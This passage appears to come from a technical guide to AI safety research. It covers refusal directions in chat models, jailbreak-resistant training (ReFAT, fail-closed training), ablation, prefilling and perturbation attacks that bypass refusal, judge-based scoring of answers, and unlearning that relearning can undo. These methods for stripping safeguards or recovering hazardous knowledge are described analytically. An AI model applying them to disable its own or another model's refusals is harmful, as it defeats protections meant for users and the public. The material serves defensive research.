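If a model's ordinary refusal depends on one direction, training might give the model another route to refusal. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, tried this with a method called ReFAT. They first studied jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. In three chat models, successful jailbreaks from four methods all shifted activations away from the refusal direction. When Yu and colleagues reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working.

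ReFAT ablates the refusal direction during part of the training on harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway. It recomputes the direction regularly because training changes the model's activations. It also trains on harmless requests, without ablation, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. After training, the model runs without ablation.

Yu and colleagues then ablated the refusal direction and measured how often each model gave harmful answers. As a control, they trained the same models on the same refusals without the ablation.

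| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The control shows that extra practice at refusing accounts for little of the improvement in Llama but more of it in Gemma. In this test, the experimenters set the component along the direction to its average for harmless requests, because zeroing it had seriously degraded performance in small early trials. Using the average makes general damage a less likely explanation for the harmful answers, but it also means the figures aren't directly comparable with those from Coalson and Hong.

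A low rate after ReFAT can mean that the model has gained a second route to refusal, or that refusal has moved to a single new route that the difference of means no longer captures. To tell which, an experimenter would have to find the new route and remove it while leaving the old direction in place. If refusal then stops, it has moved to the new route, but if it continues until both are removed, the model has redundant routes.

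### Fail-closed training

Coalson and Hong tried to build redundancy deliberately by training against the loss of many directions at once. Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model.
2. Erase that direction and every earlier one from the activations on harmful requests.
3. Train the model to refuse those requests anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

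Each round should force the model to refuse without relying on any direction found so far. The procedure resembles the re-probing loop, but with training between rounds.

The erasure in step 2 has to treat the directions as a group. Take h = (4, 3, 2) and the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Erasing the first gives (0, 3, 2), and then erasing the second gives (−1.44, 1.08, 2), which again has a component along the first. Coalson and Hong instead project out the whole space that the directions span:

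h' = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the directions. In the example, this gives (0, 0, 2), which has no component along either direction.

Five chat models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters each went through ten rounds of training and were then tested against six published jailbreak methods. Three of these methods optimised their prompts against each trained model, which is a harder test than reusing prompts built for the original model. The average success rate across all models and attacks was 1.6%. The table also gives the share of 50 harmless but suspicious-looking requests that each model answered.

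| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Suspicious-looking requests answered before | Answered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

Coalson and Hong report 88.5% average compliance with harmless requests. That average weights ordinary and suspicious-looking requests equally. The trained models answered almost all of the ordinary requests and about 80% of the suspicious-looking ones. Training added few unnecessary refusals in Llama 3 and Qwen but a substantial number in Llama 2 and Gemma 2 9B.

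A model can resist most jailbreak prompts while its refusal still depends heavily on one direction, so the low attack rate does not by itself show redundancy. Latent adversarial training (LAT), a rival method that trains models to resist harmful disturbances to their activations, had an average attack rate of 2.1%, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. Yet erasing one direction made the LAT version of Llama 3 8B give harmful answers to 51.5% of requests, and the LAT version of Gemma 2 2B to 56.5%.

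### Testing whether the new routes are independent

Coalson and Hong tested redundancy directly by removing, one after another, the ten directions that their procedure had found in Llama 3 8B. Erasing all ten raised harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. For comparison, they trained another version in which each round erased only the newest direction. Removing the ten directions from this version raised its harmful answers to 97%.

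The comparison version also shows why addition is a weak test of independence. Five of its directions could each push compliance with harmless requests below 80% when added alone, the same number as in the fail-closed model. Judged by addition, the two models would look similarly redundant, although only the fail-closed model was. The result is also relevant to ReFAT because it shows that training against the loss of one direction at a time can produce many refusal directions without a working backup. However, the comparison version is not ReFAT, and Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their experiments because they could not reliably reproduce its results.

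The 1% result shows that refusal can survive without those ten directions, but it is weaker evidence that the ten are separate routes. Some other mechanism must produce the refusals when all ten are erased, and it might also produce most of them when nothing is erased. The test also used conditions close to those of training, which had rewarded the model for refusing with its known directions erased, though the requests were different. A stricter test would disable the remaining mechanism and check whether any one of the ten directions could sustain refusal alone.

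Coalson and Hong optimised a new refusal direction for the trained Llama 3 8B. Erasing it produced harmful answers to 17% of requests, far below the original model's 93% but well above the 1% from erasing all ten directions found during training. So those ten did not include every direction that still mattered, and anyone testing such a model should search it again instead of reusing directions found earlier. In the other three models Coalson and Hong tested this way, erasing a newly optimised direction produced harmful answers to at most 1.5% of requests.

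The last five of Llama's ten directions were almost inactive on every kind of prompt, with cosine similarities to the model's activations near zero. Coalson and Hong suggest that the model may have learned non-linear ways to refuse in later rounds, which a search for directions can't describe. Another possibility is that training created dormant backups. The model was trained to refuse with its earlier directions erased, so a route to refusal that works only when they are erased would have met the training objective. Measuring the last five directions while the first five are erased would show whether the last five become active.

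The first five directions were active on harmful requests, and jailbreaks weakened them by 10% to 58%. Some attacks strongly suppressed the first two but had less effect on the next three. Coalson and Hong attribute the attacks' failure to the remaining activity. To confirm this, they would need to erase the directions an attack leaves active and check whether the attack then succeeds.

One experiment disabled individual neurons associated with safety, a kind of damage that the training had not included. In three of the four original models, this bypassed refusal on at least 85% of requests while reducing accuracy on ordinary tasks by less than 8%. The trained models lost about 19% of their accuracy before reaching the same rate. Refusal therefore seems to have become more entangled with general ability, or more widely spread, at the level of neurons too. But the test counted any response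 that did not begin like a refusal as a success, so incoherent text from a damaged model could have raised the rates.

### Attacks that do not target a direction

Redundant directions may not help once an answer has begun. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the first few words of a compliant answer and the model continues from there. Fail-closed training lowered the average success of these attacks from 49.6% to 21.7%, but Llama 3 8B, which had kept refusing with all ten directions erased, still gave harmful answers 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. Its extra routes to refusal may act mainly before the answer starts, or they may be too weak to reverse one that has begun.

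Repeated attempts also raised the success rate. Coalson and Hong tried thousands of random spelling and capitalisation changes for each request and counted a request as answered if any version worked. The attacks succeeded on 14% of requests for the trained Llama 2 7B and 12% for the trained Gemma 2 2B, compared with 98% and 82% for the original models. A 1% average over single attempts can therefore understate the risk from someone who keeps trying.

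Yu and colleagues found that some successful attacks on a ReFAT-trained model made it answer in Italian or very colloquial English. They had computed the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest using prompts with more varied language. Fail-closed training could have the same weakness, since ten directions computed from similar prompts may all miss refusals that work differently in another language.

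For both defences, it is still unclear what happens when someone ablates SAE features in the trained model, which is where dormant features could matter most. Coalson and Hong tested only models without special training in step-by-step reasoning, and they note that reasoning models may refuse through different, non-linear mechanisms.

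## Checking whole answers for recovery or a changed form of refusal

Most of the refusal experiments described so far reduce each answer to a yes or no, such as whether a classifier judged it harmful or whether it opened like a refusal. Such measures can miss a refusal that comes later in the answer or uses different words. In the polite sign-off example, a test that searches for "Kind regards" will wrongly count the sign-off as removed if the edited model now closes with "Best wishes", and a test that reads only the first 50 words will miss a sign-off that comes later.

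### Phrase lists and opening words

Phrase matching counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I cannot". *INSEP* (2026), a paper on defending models against the removal of refusal, describes a version, based on the one Arditi and colleagues used, that looks for 23 phrases in the first 150 characters. A refusal that comes later or uses other wording therefore counts as compliance. The pattern first used in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. That study also counted every answer under 50 characters as a refusal, so "The capital is Canberra." would count as one.

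*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured how well opening words identify a refusal. Qwen2.5 7B began 87 of its 91 refusals on one benchmark of harmful requests with "I'm sorry, but I". Yet on a wider set of prompts, a detector based on known openings missed 20% of this model's refusals, the highest miss rate among the seven models tested. The lowest was 2.5%. Most of the missed refusals opened with deflection, pushback or unlisted wording, and only 4.3% started to comply before refusing. The answers were at most 128 tokens long, so the 4.3% leaves out any refusals that would have come later. The models were also unedited, and an ablation may change their wording further.

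First-token probability is more sensitive, because it can change slightly even when the answer stays the same. Yeo and colleagues used the probability that an answer begins with "I". But "I'd be happy to help" also begins with "I", and a refusal can begin with "Sorry" or "Unfortunately".

*Steering the CensorShip* (2025) extends this approach to the first 15 tokens. It generates five continuations, scores each from 1 for full refusal to −1 for full compliance, and weights the scores by the continuations' probabilities. Text that matches no pattern is treated as possible compliance and scores −0.5. An edit that made the model produce gibberish would therefore lower the refusal score as if the model had begun to help.

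### Harm classifiers and model judges

A harm classifier rates the content of the answer, so gibberish usually gets a low score. Researchers who treat every low score as a refusal can therefore mistake gibberish for refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) counts any score below 0.4 as a refusal and gives unfinished answers a score of 0, so a model that reaches its length limit while still reasoning counts as refusing.

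A low harm score can also come from a model that complied but answered poorly. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on hazardous requests in a specialised area of biology. Ten models refused nothing, but the share of their answers that an automated screen flagged as plausibly harmful ranged from 0% to 24.4%. When a model rarely refuses but has a low rate, Quan and colleagues attribute this to limited ability.

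A model judge is another language model prompted to read and label each answer. It can recognise unfamiliar wording and assess coherence separately. The judge in *INSEP* answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the reply refuses, whether it is coherent, and whether it directly attempts the request. A separate classifier scores harm. Wang and colleagues' judge first screens out answers that are severely repetitive, substantially incoherent or without meaningful content.

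A capable judge can still miss a recovery if it is given too little of the answer. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), the judge is given at most 100 tokens, so it cannot detect a later refusal. Its only labels are refusal and compliance, so it cannot mark an answer as incoherent.

The results also depend on the judge's rules for what counts as a refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts both vague replies with no substance and on-topic answers that omit the harmful specifics. Another study might classify the vague replies as deflections and the on-topic answers as partial help, and so report a lower refusal rate for the same answers.

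Judges agree well with people on plain refusals. Joad and colleagues found that WildGuard, a trained classifier, matched the consensus of three annotators on 96.3% of answers, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. These figures exclude answers the annotators disagreed on, which were probably the hardest. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a model judge matched the human labels on 95 of 100 answers. But *Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that classifiers trained on generic data may miss the refusal patterns of a particular application.

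Agreement on less clear-cut labels varies more. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports it as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On 200 answers sorted into help, deflection and hard refusal, the judge's kappa with two reviewers was 0.89 and 0.93. The judge applied two other labels, engagement and harm, too often, and kappa for these was between 0.50 and 0.59.

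In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) had two people code 128 Chinese-language answers to politically sensitive questions. They agreed perfectly on which were refusals, but their kappa for evasion was only 0.40. On 96 answers from an ablation experiment it was 0.93, so agreement on one set of answers may not carry over to another. He also found that AI judges labeled answers as evasive two to three times as often as people did. An examiner should therefore check each label separately, using answers from the edited model.

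### When refusals turn into something else

Frank's ablation experiment shows how little we can learn from counting refusals alone. He removed a direction associated with politically sensitive topics from Qwen3 8B, and none of the 96 resulting answers was a refusal, but only 1% were accurate. Another 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave a wrong date, 14% lost the topic and 19% were garbled. Some of the edits were strong enough to damage coherence by themselves, which may explain some of these failures. In three other models, the share of accurate answers rose from 47% before the ablation to 53% after it.

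Khindkar and Povarova (2026) found in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* that ablation turned some refusals into deflections. They tested Gemma 2 9B on harmful requests and questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt says. For each kind of request, they ablated SAE features associated with it, then assessed the answers with phrase matching and a model judge. The judge labelled an answer a deflection if it changed the subject or framing without explicitly refusing.

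| Requests and model | Judge: refusal | Judge: deflection | Judge: neither | Phrase matching: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the model itself, intact | 65% | 35% | 0% | 100% |
| About the model itself, ablated | 40% | 50% | 10% | 35% |
| Harmful, intact | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Harmful, ablated | 70% | 5% | 25% | 55% |

Phrase matching suggests that 65% of refusals to questions about the model itself disappeared after the ablation, but the judge still classed 90% of the answers as refusals or deflections. The phrase list had counted the intact model's deflections as refusals but missed many of the ablated model's deflections.

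Each condition had only 20 prompts, so the change from 65/35/0 to 40/50/10 means five fewer refusals, three more deflections and two more answers in neither category. Average compliance, scored separately from 0 to 5, rose by 0.20 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.55), so the data are compatible with no change in how much the model disclosed. Khindkar and Povarova also report no human check of the judge, GPT-4o mini, and judges can be unreliable on labels like deflection.

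The shift to deflection was also much weaker for harmful requests. Of the six refusals lost, one became a deflection and five became responses that were neither refusals nor deflections. Responses in this last category can be incomplete or hard to follow, so they don't necessarily give full help.

Ablating random features left refusal rates at their original level, so passing activations through the SAE was not enough to cause the changes. But the experiment did not test whether dormant features produced the deflections. The ablation may have only weakened the wording while the model still refused.

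Another of their experiments supports the idea that wording can change separately from the decision to refuse. When they added the direction for harmful requests to ten questions about the model itself, the model still refused at least 80% of the time. Listed terms associated with harm refusals rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions of the same size.

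### Recovery while the model is still being steered

A behaviour can also return partway through an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* by pushing models off topic. They asked five chat models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, and added an SAE feature for an unrelated subject at every token of the answer. A judge model counted a new attempt wherever the chat model explicitly started over, for instance with "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt from 0 to 100.

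Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. McKenzie and colleagues count an answer as a recovery if the last attempt scored higher than the first, which happened in 3.8% of all the model's answers. The four smaller models recovered in less than 1% of answers, and no model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. Because any improvement counts, a recovered answer may still be partly off topic. In one case, Llama answered a question about probability by discussing body positions, then restarted and gave a mostly relevant explanation that included a stray reference to optics.

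To find features involved in these restarts, they compared answers paired with their own questions to answers shuffled among the questions, which gave 26 features. Setting these to zero during steering reduced repeated attempts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, and recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts scored about the same as before, so the ablation had not just made the steering less disruptive.

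As a control, the researchers zeroed random features that were normally active about as often and as strongly. Repeated attempts rose slightly to 7.9% and recoveries to 4.2%, both within the margin of error. They also tested the original 26 features on 20 new questions, where repeated attempts fell from 9.6% to 5.9% and recoveries from 5.0% to 3.8%. The paper reports a 30–45% reduction in recoveries on these questions, but its figures give 24% for the full set of 26. Each condition had about 239 answers, so recoveries fell from roughly 12 to 9, which is weak confirmation.

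These restarts differ from self-repair within a forward pass, the single run that computes one token. A model produces an answer through many forward passes, each of which reads the text written so far, so off-topic text can itself trigger a correction. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by having unsteered Llama continue the beginnings of off-topic answers. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. In comparable steered runs, the model restarted only 2–3% of the time and improved about half of those answers. Restarting therefore doesn't require internal detection of the steering.

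They then asked what kept the model on topic after a correction. For 447 recovered answers, they scored three kinds of steered text for relevance. Text with no on-topic beginning averaged 8.7, text that followed an ordinary on-topic passage averaged 30.4, and the model's own text after its correction averaged 54.5. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement. The rest may partly reflect selection, because they chose these answers for having recovered but did not filter the new continuations for success.

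An examiner can separate the two kinds of recovery by controlling the answer text. At the first token, no answer text exists yet, so any compensation must occur as the model processes the prompt. If the behaviour returns only later, the examiner can replace the partial answer with neutral text of the same length, keep the edit in place, and check whether the behaviour still returns.

McKenzie and colleagues added a distracting signal rather than ablating refusal, so their 3.8% does not estimate how often refusal would return after an ablation. Their measure also misses recoveries without an explicit restart. They tried a broader judge to catch these, but a human rater gave an average of only 3.3 out of 10 to answers that the judge had rated at least 8 for recovery.

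### A scoring scheme for full answers

A scoring scheme should keep these outcomes separate. The examples below use a hypothetical model that was trained to withhold film endings, then edited, and then asked how a film ends.

| Outcome | What the answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Explicitly declines | "I don't give away endings." |
| Deflection | Neither declines nor answers | "The director is known for surprises." |
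| Partial help | Gives some of what the user asked for | "One of the brothers dies." |
| Full help | Answers the question correctly | "The younger brother dies and the elder keeps the farm." |
| Incoherence | Has no usable meaning | "The ends film the the ends." |
| Recovery after a start | Begins to answer, then turns back | "The younger brother… actually, I shouldn't spoil it." |

The examiner should record recovery in addition to one of the other labels, because a model that gives away the whole ending and then apologises has still provided full help. The label should reflect the most help given anywhere in the answer, and a separate note should record where the model returned to refusing. A fluent but invented ending also needs its own note, since it is neither help nor incoherence. If an answer reaches the length limit, the examiner should rerun it with a higher limit before scoring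 it.

Suppose the intact model refuses in 95 of 100 trials and answers fully in the other 5. After the edit, it refuses in 20, deflects in 40, answers partially in 10, answers fully in 10 and is incoherent in 20. Phrase matching might show refusals falling from 95% to 20%, but full answers have risen only from 5% to 10%.

Two people should label a sample of the answers without knowing which model produced them, and the examiner should report their agreement for each label. The sample also has to be large enough for the outcome being measured. With 20 answers, an observed rate of 40% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 61%. If a model recovers in 3.8% of answers, a test of 20 independent answers has a 46% chance of containing no recovery, compared with 2% for a test of 100.

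## Deciding whether a behaviour was removed or hidden

An examiner has to use the ablations, the new probes and the scored answers to decide what happened to the behaviour. "The edit removed it" can mean at least four things, and each meaning below generally needs stronger evidence than the one before it.

| Claim | Test that supports it | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour does not appear on the tested inputs | Score full answers to prompts that played no part in designing the edit | The behaviour appears in those answers |
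| The known route no longer produces it | Track the edited signal through every later layer | The signal returns at a later layer, and erasing it there reduces the behaviour further |
| No tested probe can read it | Fit new probes to the edited model's activations, with controls | A new probe beats its controls on held-out prompts |
| It does not return under a stated effort | Try new kinds of input or a fixed amount of retraining, and retrain a model that never had the behaviour for comparison | New inputs bring the behaviour back, or it returns faster or more fully than in the comparison model |

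The order of the claims is only approximate, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses. The third claim can therefore be false even if the behaviour never comes back.

An edit applied only while the model runs cannot support the fourth claim, because it leaves the weights unchanged and switching it off restores the behaviour. Making the same edit in the weights removes the option of switching it off, but leaves most of the network that computed the signal unchanged. Only a test can show whether light retraining would bring the behaviour back.

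### Training that goes around a behaviour

Changing the weights does not guarantee removal either. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) made GPT-2 medium less toxic using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely. On 1,199 prompts chosen to elicit extreme toxicity, the model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

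Each neuron in an MLP layer adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds to what is already there. Lee, Bai and colleagues found neurons whose vectors promoted toxic words. Training barely changed these vectors (the cosine similarity between old and new was above 0.99), but the neurons activated less because many small changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that kept the stream away from the values that activate them.

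Suppose a toy neuron outputs max(0, x − 3), so it gives 2 when x is 5. If training lowers x to 2.5, the neuron gives 0, although the neuron itself has not changed. Making it twice as sensitive to x, so that it outputs max(0, 2x − 3), restores the output to 2. Training had reduced the model's toxicity on the tested prompts, but Lee, Bai and colleagues undid the reduction with a similar small change to the weights of seven toxic neurons, which raised the toxicity score to 0.458.

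Later that year, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-authored, corrected part of this account. The researchers took the model from before DPO training and set only its toxic neurons to their average activity after training. In GPT-2 medium, this produced 24% of the drop in toxicity that training had achieved, and in three newer models between 2.5% and 17%. Most of the effect of training came from small shifts spread across all the MLP neurons. So strengthening a few components can restore a behaviour even if suppressing those components was not the main way that training reduced it.

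Yang and colleagues also built a run-time edit that imitates these shifts. In Mistral 7B, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.507 to 0.191. The strongest version of the edit lowered it to 0.038, though it also made the model's continuations of ordinary text match the originals less well. Since the edit lowered the score more than training did without changing any weights, the toxicity score seems to be a poor measure of removal.

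### Bringing back what a model was meant to forget

Researchers often test unlearning, which means making a trained model lose particular knowledge or skills, by retraining the model, but the result can be hard to interpret. In an early experiment, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) took small models that label names in text and disabled the half of their neurons most associated with place names. In one model, DistilBERT, accuracy fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then climbed back to 0.915 after two passes through the training data. Neurons that had responded to similar concepts took over the role of the disabled ones. But the retraining taught the models the same task again, so the recovery does not show that the knowledge had survived. Another model also recovered after losing randomly chosen neurons, though more slowly.

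Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that can't be inferred from each other. For example, whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949 can't be worked out from the dates of other events. If the retrained model recovers many such held-out dates, they must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

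This gives an exact meaning to removal. Let θ be the original weights, U the unlearning procedure and Y the correct answer. The procedure has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The edited weights would then give no clue to whether the answer was 1948 or 1949.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B and reported

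recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts the model learned in pretraining, the rate was above 88% with every method, so the methods had mostly hidden them. For invented birthdays the experimenters taught it by fine-tuning, the rate was below 35% with two of the three methods.

These low rates may reflect complete removal. The questions had four options, so guessing gives about 25%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, which would count as a "recovery rate" of 35% if the original model scored 90%. But Deeb and Roger suspect that recently taught facts are unusually easy to remove, and they recommend testing with facts learned in pretraining.

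They also explain that a failed recovery doesn't prove removal, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. They note that probes had failed to read the supposedly forgotten knowledge in models edited with one of the methods, representation misdirection (RMU), although jailbreaks could still extract it. The third claim can therefore hold while the fourth fails.

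### Unlearning results from 2025 and 2026

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, extended retraining tests to skills. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages until their outputs were almost identical. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, which suggests that matching the outputs had suppressed its Korean ability without fully removing it.

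A third model started from random weights and learned to imitate the same English-only model. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Since all three models began the Korean training with nearly the same outputs, the bilingual model's advantage must have come from what remained in its old weights.

This suggests that training a fresh network on the edited model's outputs could make unlearning last. A version that needs less compute adds random noise to the old weights, then trains that network on the same outputs. At its strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. Those results come from small models and artificial tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, the method also slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge, but scores on a test of general knowledge were 4.88% lower on average,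 and other methods achieved a similar trade-off.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used Deeb and Roger's test on Llama 3.1 8B. The questions below cover hazardous cybersecurity knowledge.

| Method | Correct after unlearning | Correct after retraining on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | not tested |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
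| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with filtered updates | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| The same, plus their method | 25.9% | 31.6% |

RMU pushes a model's activations on the target text towards a random vector, and MLP Breaking turns the outputs of MLP layers away from their original directions. The filtering, which other researchers developed earlier, stops training from changing the weights in ways that many texts share. Xiao and colleagues add a method that also ignores the directions along which activations vary most.

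They argue that ordinary unlearning changes mainly these high-variance directions, and that retraining reverses changes along them first. In a simplified model of training, the share of a change that retraining reverses is roughly

1 − exp(−c × variance × steps)

where c is a constant. Suppose c × steps is 2. A direction with variance 1 then recovers 86% of its original state, and one with variance 0.05 recovers about 10%. With ten times as many steps, the formula gives 63% for the second direction, which is why a claim of robustness should state how much retraining the examiner tried. Xiao and colleagues argue that, in practice, the training signal along such low-variance directions averages out, which would prevent a reliable recovery.

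The main results don't include a model that never learned the material, so we can't tell whether complete removal would lower the 31.6% figure further. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), by contrast, retrains unlearned models on a small part of the forgotten data and compares them with a model trained only on the remaining data. One of its methods stays close to that baseline throughout.

Recent methods still often suppress knowledge without removing it. One method in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) lowers Zephyr 7B's accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions from 54.4% to 25.6%, close to guessing, but the paper says this may not be true erasure and that relearning can restore the knowledge. Xiao and colleagues tested mainly retraining and warn against treating unlearning as a complete guarantee. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) attacks unlearned models in several other ways, including steering and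 putting examples in the prompt, because suppressing outputs does not guarantee robustness.

### Stored knowledge and standby routes

The unlearning results apply only partly to dormant features. In both cases, a model's normal answers may not show what its weights still make possible. But stored knowledge is information in the weights, whereas a backup route is a computation that starts when another one fails. Prakash and colleagues changed no weights in their refusal experiments, so the dormant features switched on without training. A relearning test does change the weights. If the behaviour returns, the test alone can't show whether training lifted the suppression, strengthened a backup route or built a new one.

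Deeb and Roger's test also doesn't work for behaviours, because it depends on facts that a model can't infer from one another, such as historical dates. A model retrained to flatter poets will probably flatter novelists too, even if it never flattered anyone before. Deeb and Roger say that their test does not cover skills such as coding, for a similar reason. For a behaviour, the useful evidence is how much faster retraining produces it than in a model that never had it, as in the Korean experiment.

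For refusal, the base model from before refusal training could serve as a comparison. If an edited chat model relearned to refuse from fewer examples than the base model needed, some of its earlier refusal training probably survived the edit. The comparison would be imperfect, because chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions, and that alone might speed up relearning.

### An audit of suppressed flattery

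To see how the four claims work together, suppose a writing assistant flatters the author in 60% of its replies to 200 test prompts. An engineer erases a flattery direction at a middle layer while the model runs, and the rate falls to 4%, or 8 replies (95% confidence interval about 2% to 8%).

The examiner runs the edited model again and fits new probes to the later layers. The edited model rarely flatters, so its replies provide too few positive labels. The examiner instead labels each prompt by whether the intact model flattered the author, and uses equal numbers of prompts with each label. On held-out prompts, the best new probe is right 90% of the time, compared with 55% when the examiner repeats the whole search with shuffled labels.

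Finally, the examiner keeps the original edit in place and adds the new probe's direction at that probe's layer. Flattery rises to 41%. Adding a random direction of the same size gives 5%, only two replies more than the edited model produced with nothing added.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No flattery on tested inputs | 4% remains | False as stated, but flattery is now rare |
| The known route no longer produces it | The examiner has not tracked the erased signal through later layers | Undecided |
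| No tested probe can read it | 90%, compared with 55% for shuffled labels | Refuted |
| It does not return under a stated effort | 41% after adding the new direction | Refuted for this intervention; new inputs and retraining not tested |

The examiner can conclude that the edit suppresses flattery on the tested inputs and that a usable route to flattery remains. The audit does not show that this route was a backup in the intact model. The new direction may be a later step on the original route, because if the edit interrupts that route early on, adding the signal further along will still produce flattery. The direction may also belong to a second route that was active all along.

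To test for a backup, the examiner should first check whether the new direction already separated the two groups of prompts in the intact model. If it did not, the examiner should then hold the direction at its intact-model value in the edited model and see whether the remaining flattery falls. An unrelated ablation that does equal damage would serve as a control. This test would need many more prompts, since 8 flattering replies are too few to show a clear drop.

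Even if the direction did switch on, it restored little flattery, because the rate stayed at 4% until the examiner strengthened the direction. The probe may also have picked up a situation that invites flattery, such as an author who sounds proud, and adding that signal could lead the model to flatter. The 41% rate also doesn't show that the route is left over from the assistant's training. Most language models have read plenty of praise and could probably be pushed into producing it, just as strengthening a few toxic neurons made GPT-2 toxic again.

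### When a backup is welcome

Whether a remaining backup route is desirable depends on the behaviour. To stop a model from flattering users, an engineer has to find and disable any backup, or accept that the edit may fail when conditions change. But a backup is useful if the engineer wants the model to keep refusing harmful requests. Coalson and Hong found that six jailbreak methods all weakened the same refusal direction, by up to 83%, so a route that did not depend on this direction could keep refusal working. Their fail-closed training is meant to create such routes.

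When the aim is to remove a behaviour, even a weak sign of a backup justifies more testing, because the danger is missing one. An engineer who wants to protect the behaviour instead risks relying on a backup that doesn't work. They need to see that the model still refuses after its main route to refusal is disabled, because a dormant feature that switches on may only be responding to a disturbance.

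Xiao and colleagues warn that someone could also use persistent unlearning, which makes removal last, to strip out safety behaviours or useful knowledge.

### When suppression is enough

Someone could object that removal is an unnecessarily high standard. If the assistant stops flattering its users, it hardly matters to them whether the weights could still produce flattery. Suppression also takes fewer resources than retraining and is easier to reverse if it causes problems. Deeb and Roger partly agree, saying that safety may only require making information hard enough to access and that their own test sets a higher standard.

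It is hard to show that suppression will hold in use, because tests cover only a sample of what people will try. Deeb and Roger note that RMU resisted many automated attacks but failed against hand-written ones. Xiao and colleagues cite a finding by Fan and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on harmless, unrelated tasks can also reverse unlearning.

The objection is strongest when the developer keeps control of the weights and an occasional failure does little harm. A company that runs the writing assistant on its own servers could reasonably accept 4% flattery, provided it checks the rate on real requests and tests again after every update. It doesn't have to defend against retraining by its users, because they can't change the weights. If the company releases the weights, it needs evidence that the behaviour does not return under the amount of retraining a user could realistically afford.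 The same evidence matters for a hosted model if a single failure could do serious harm and someone might steal the weights.
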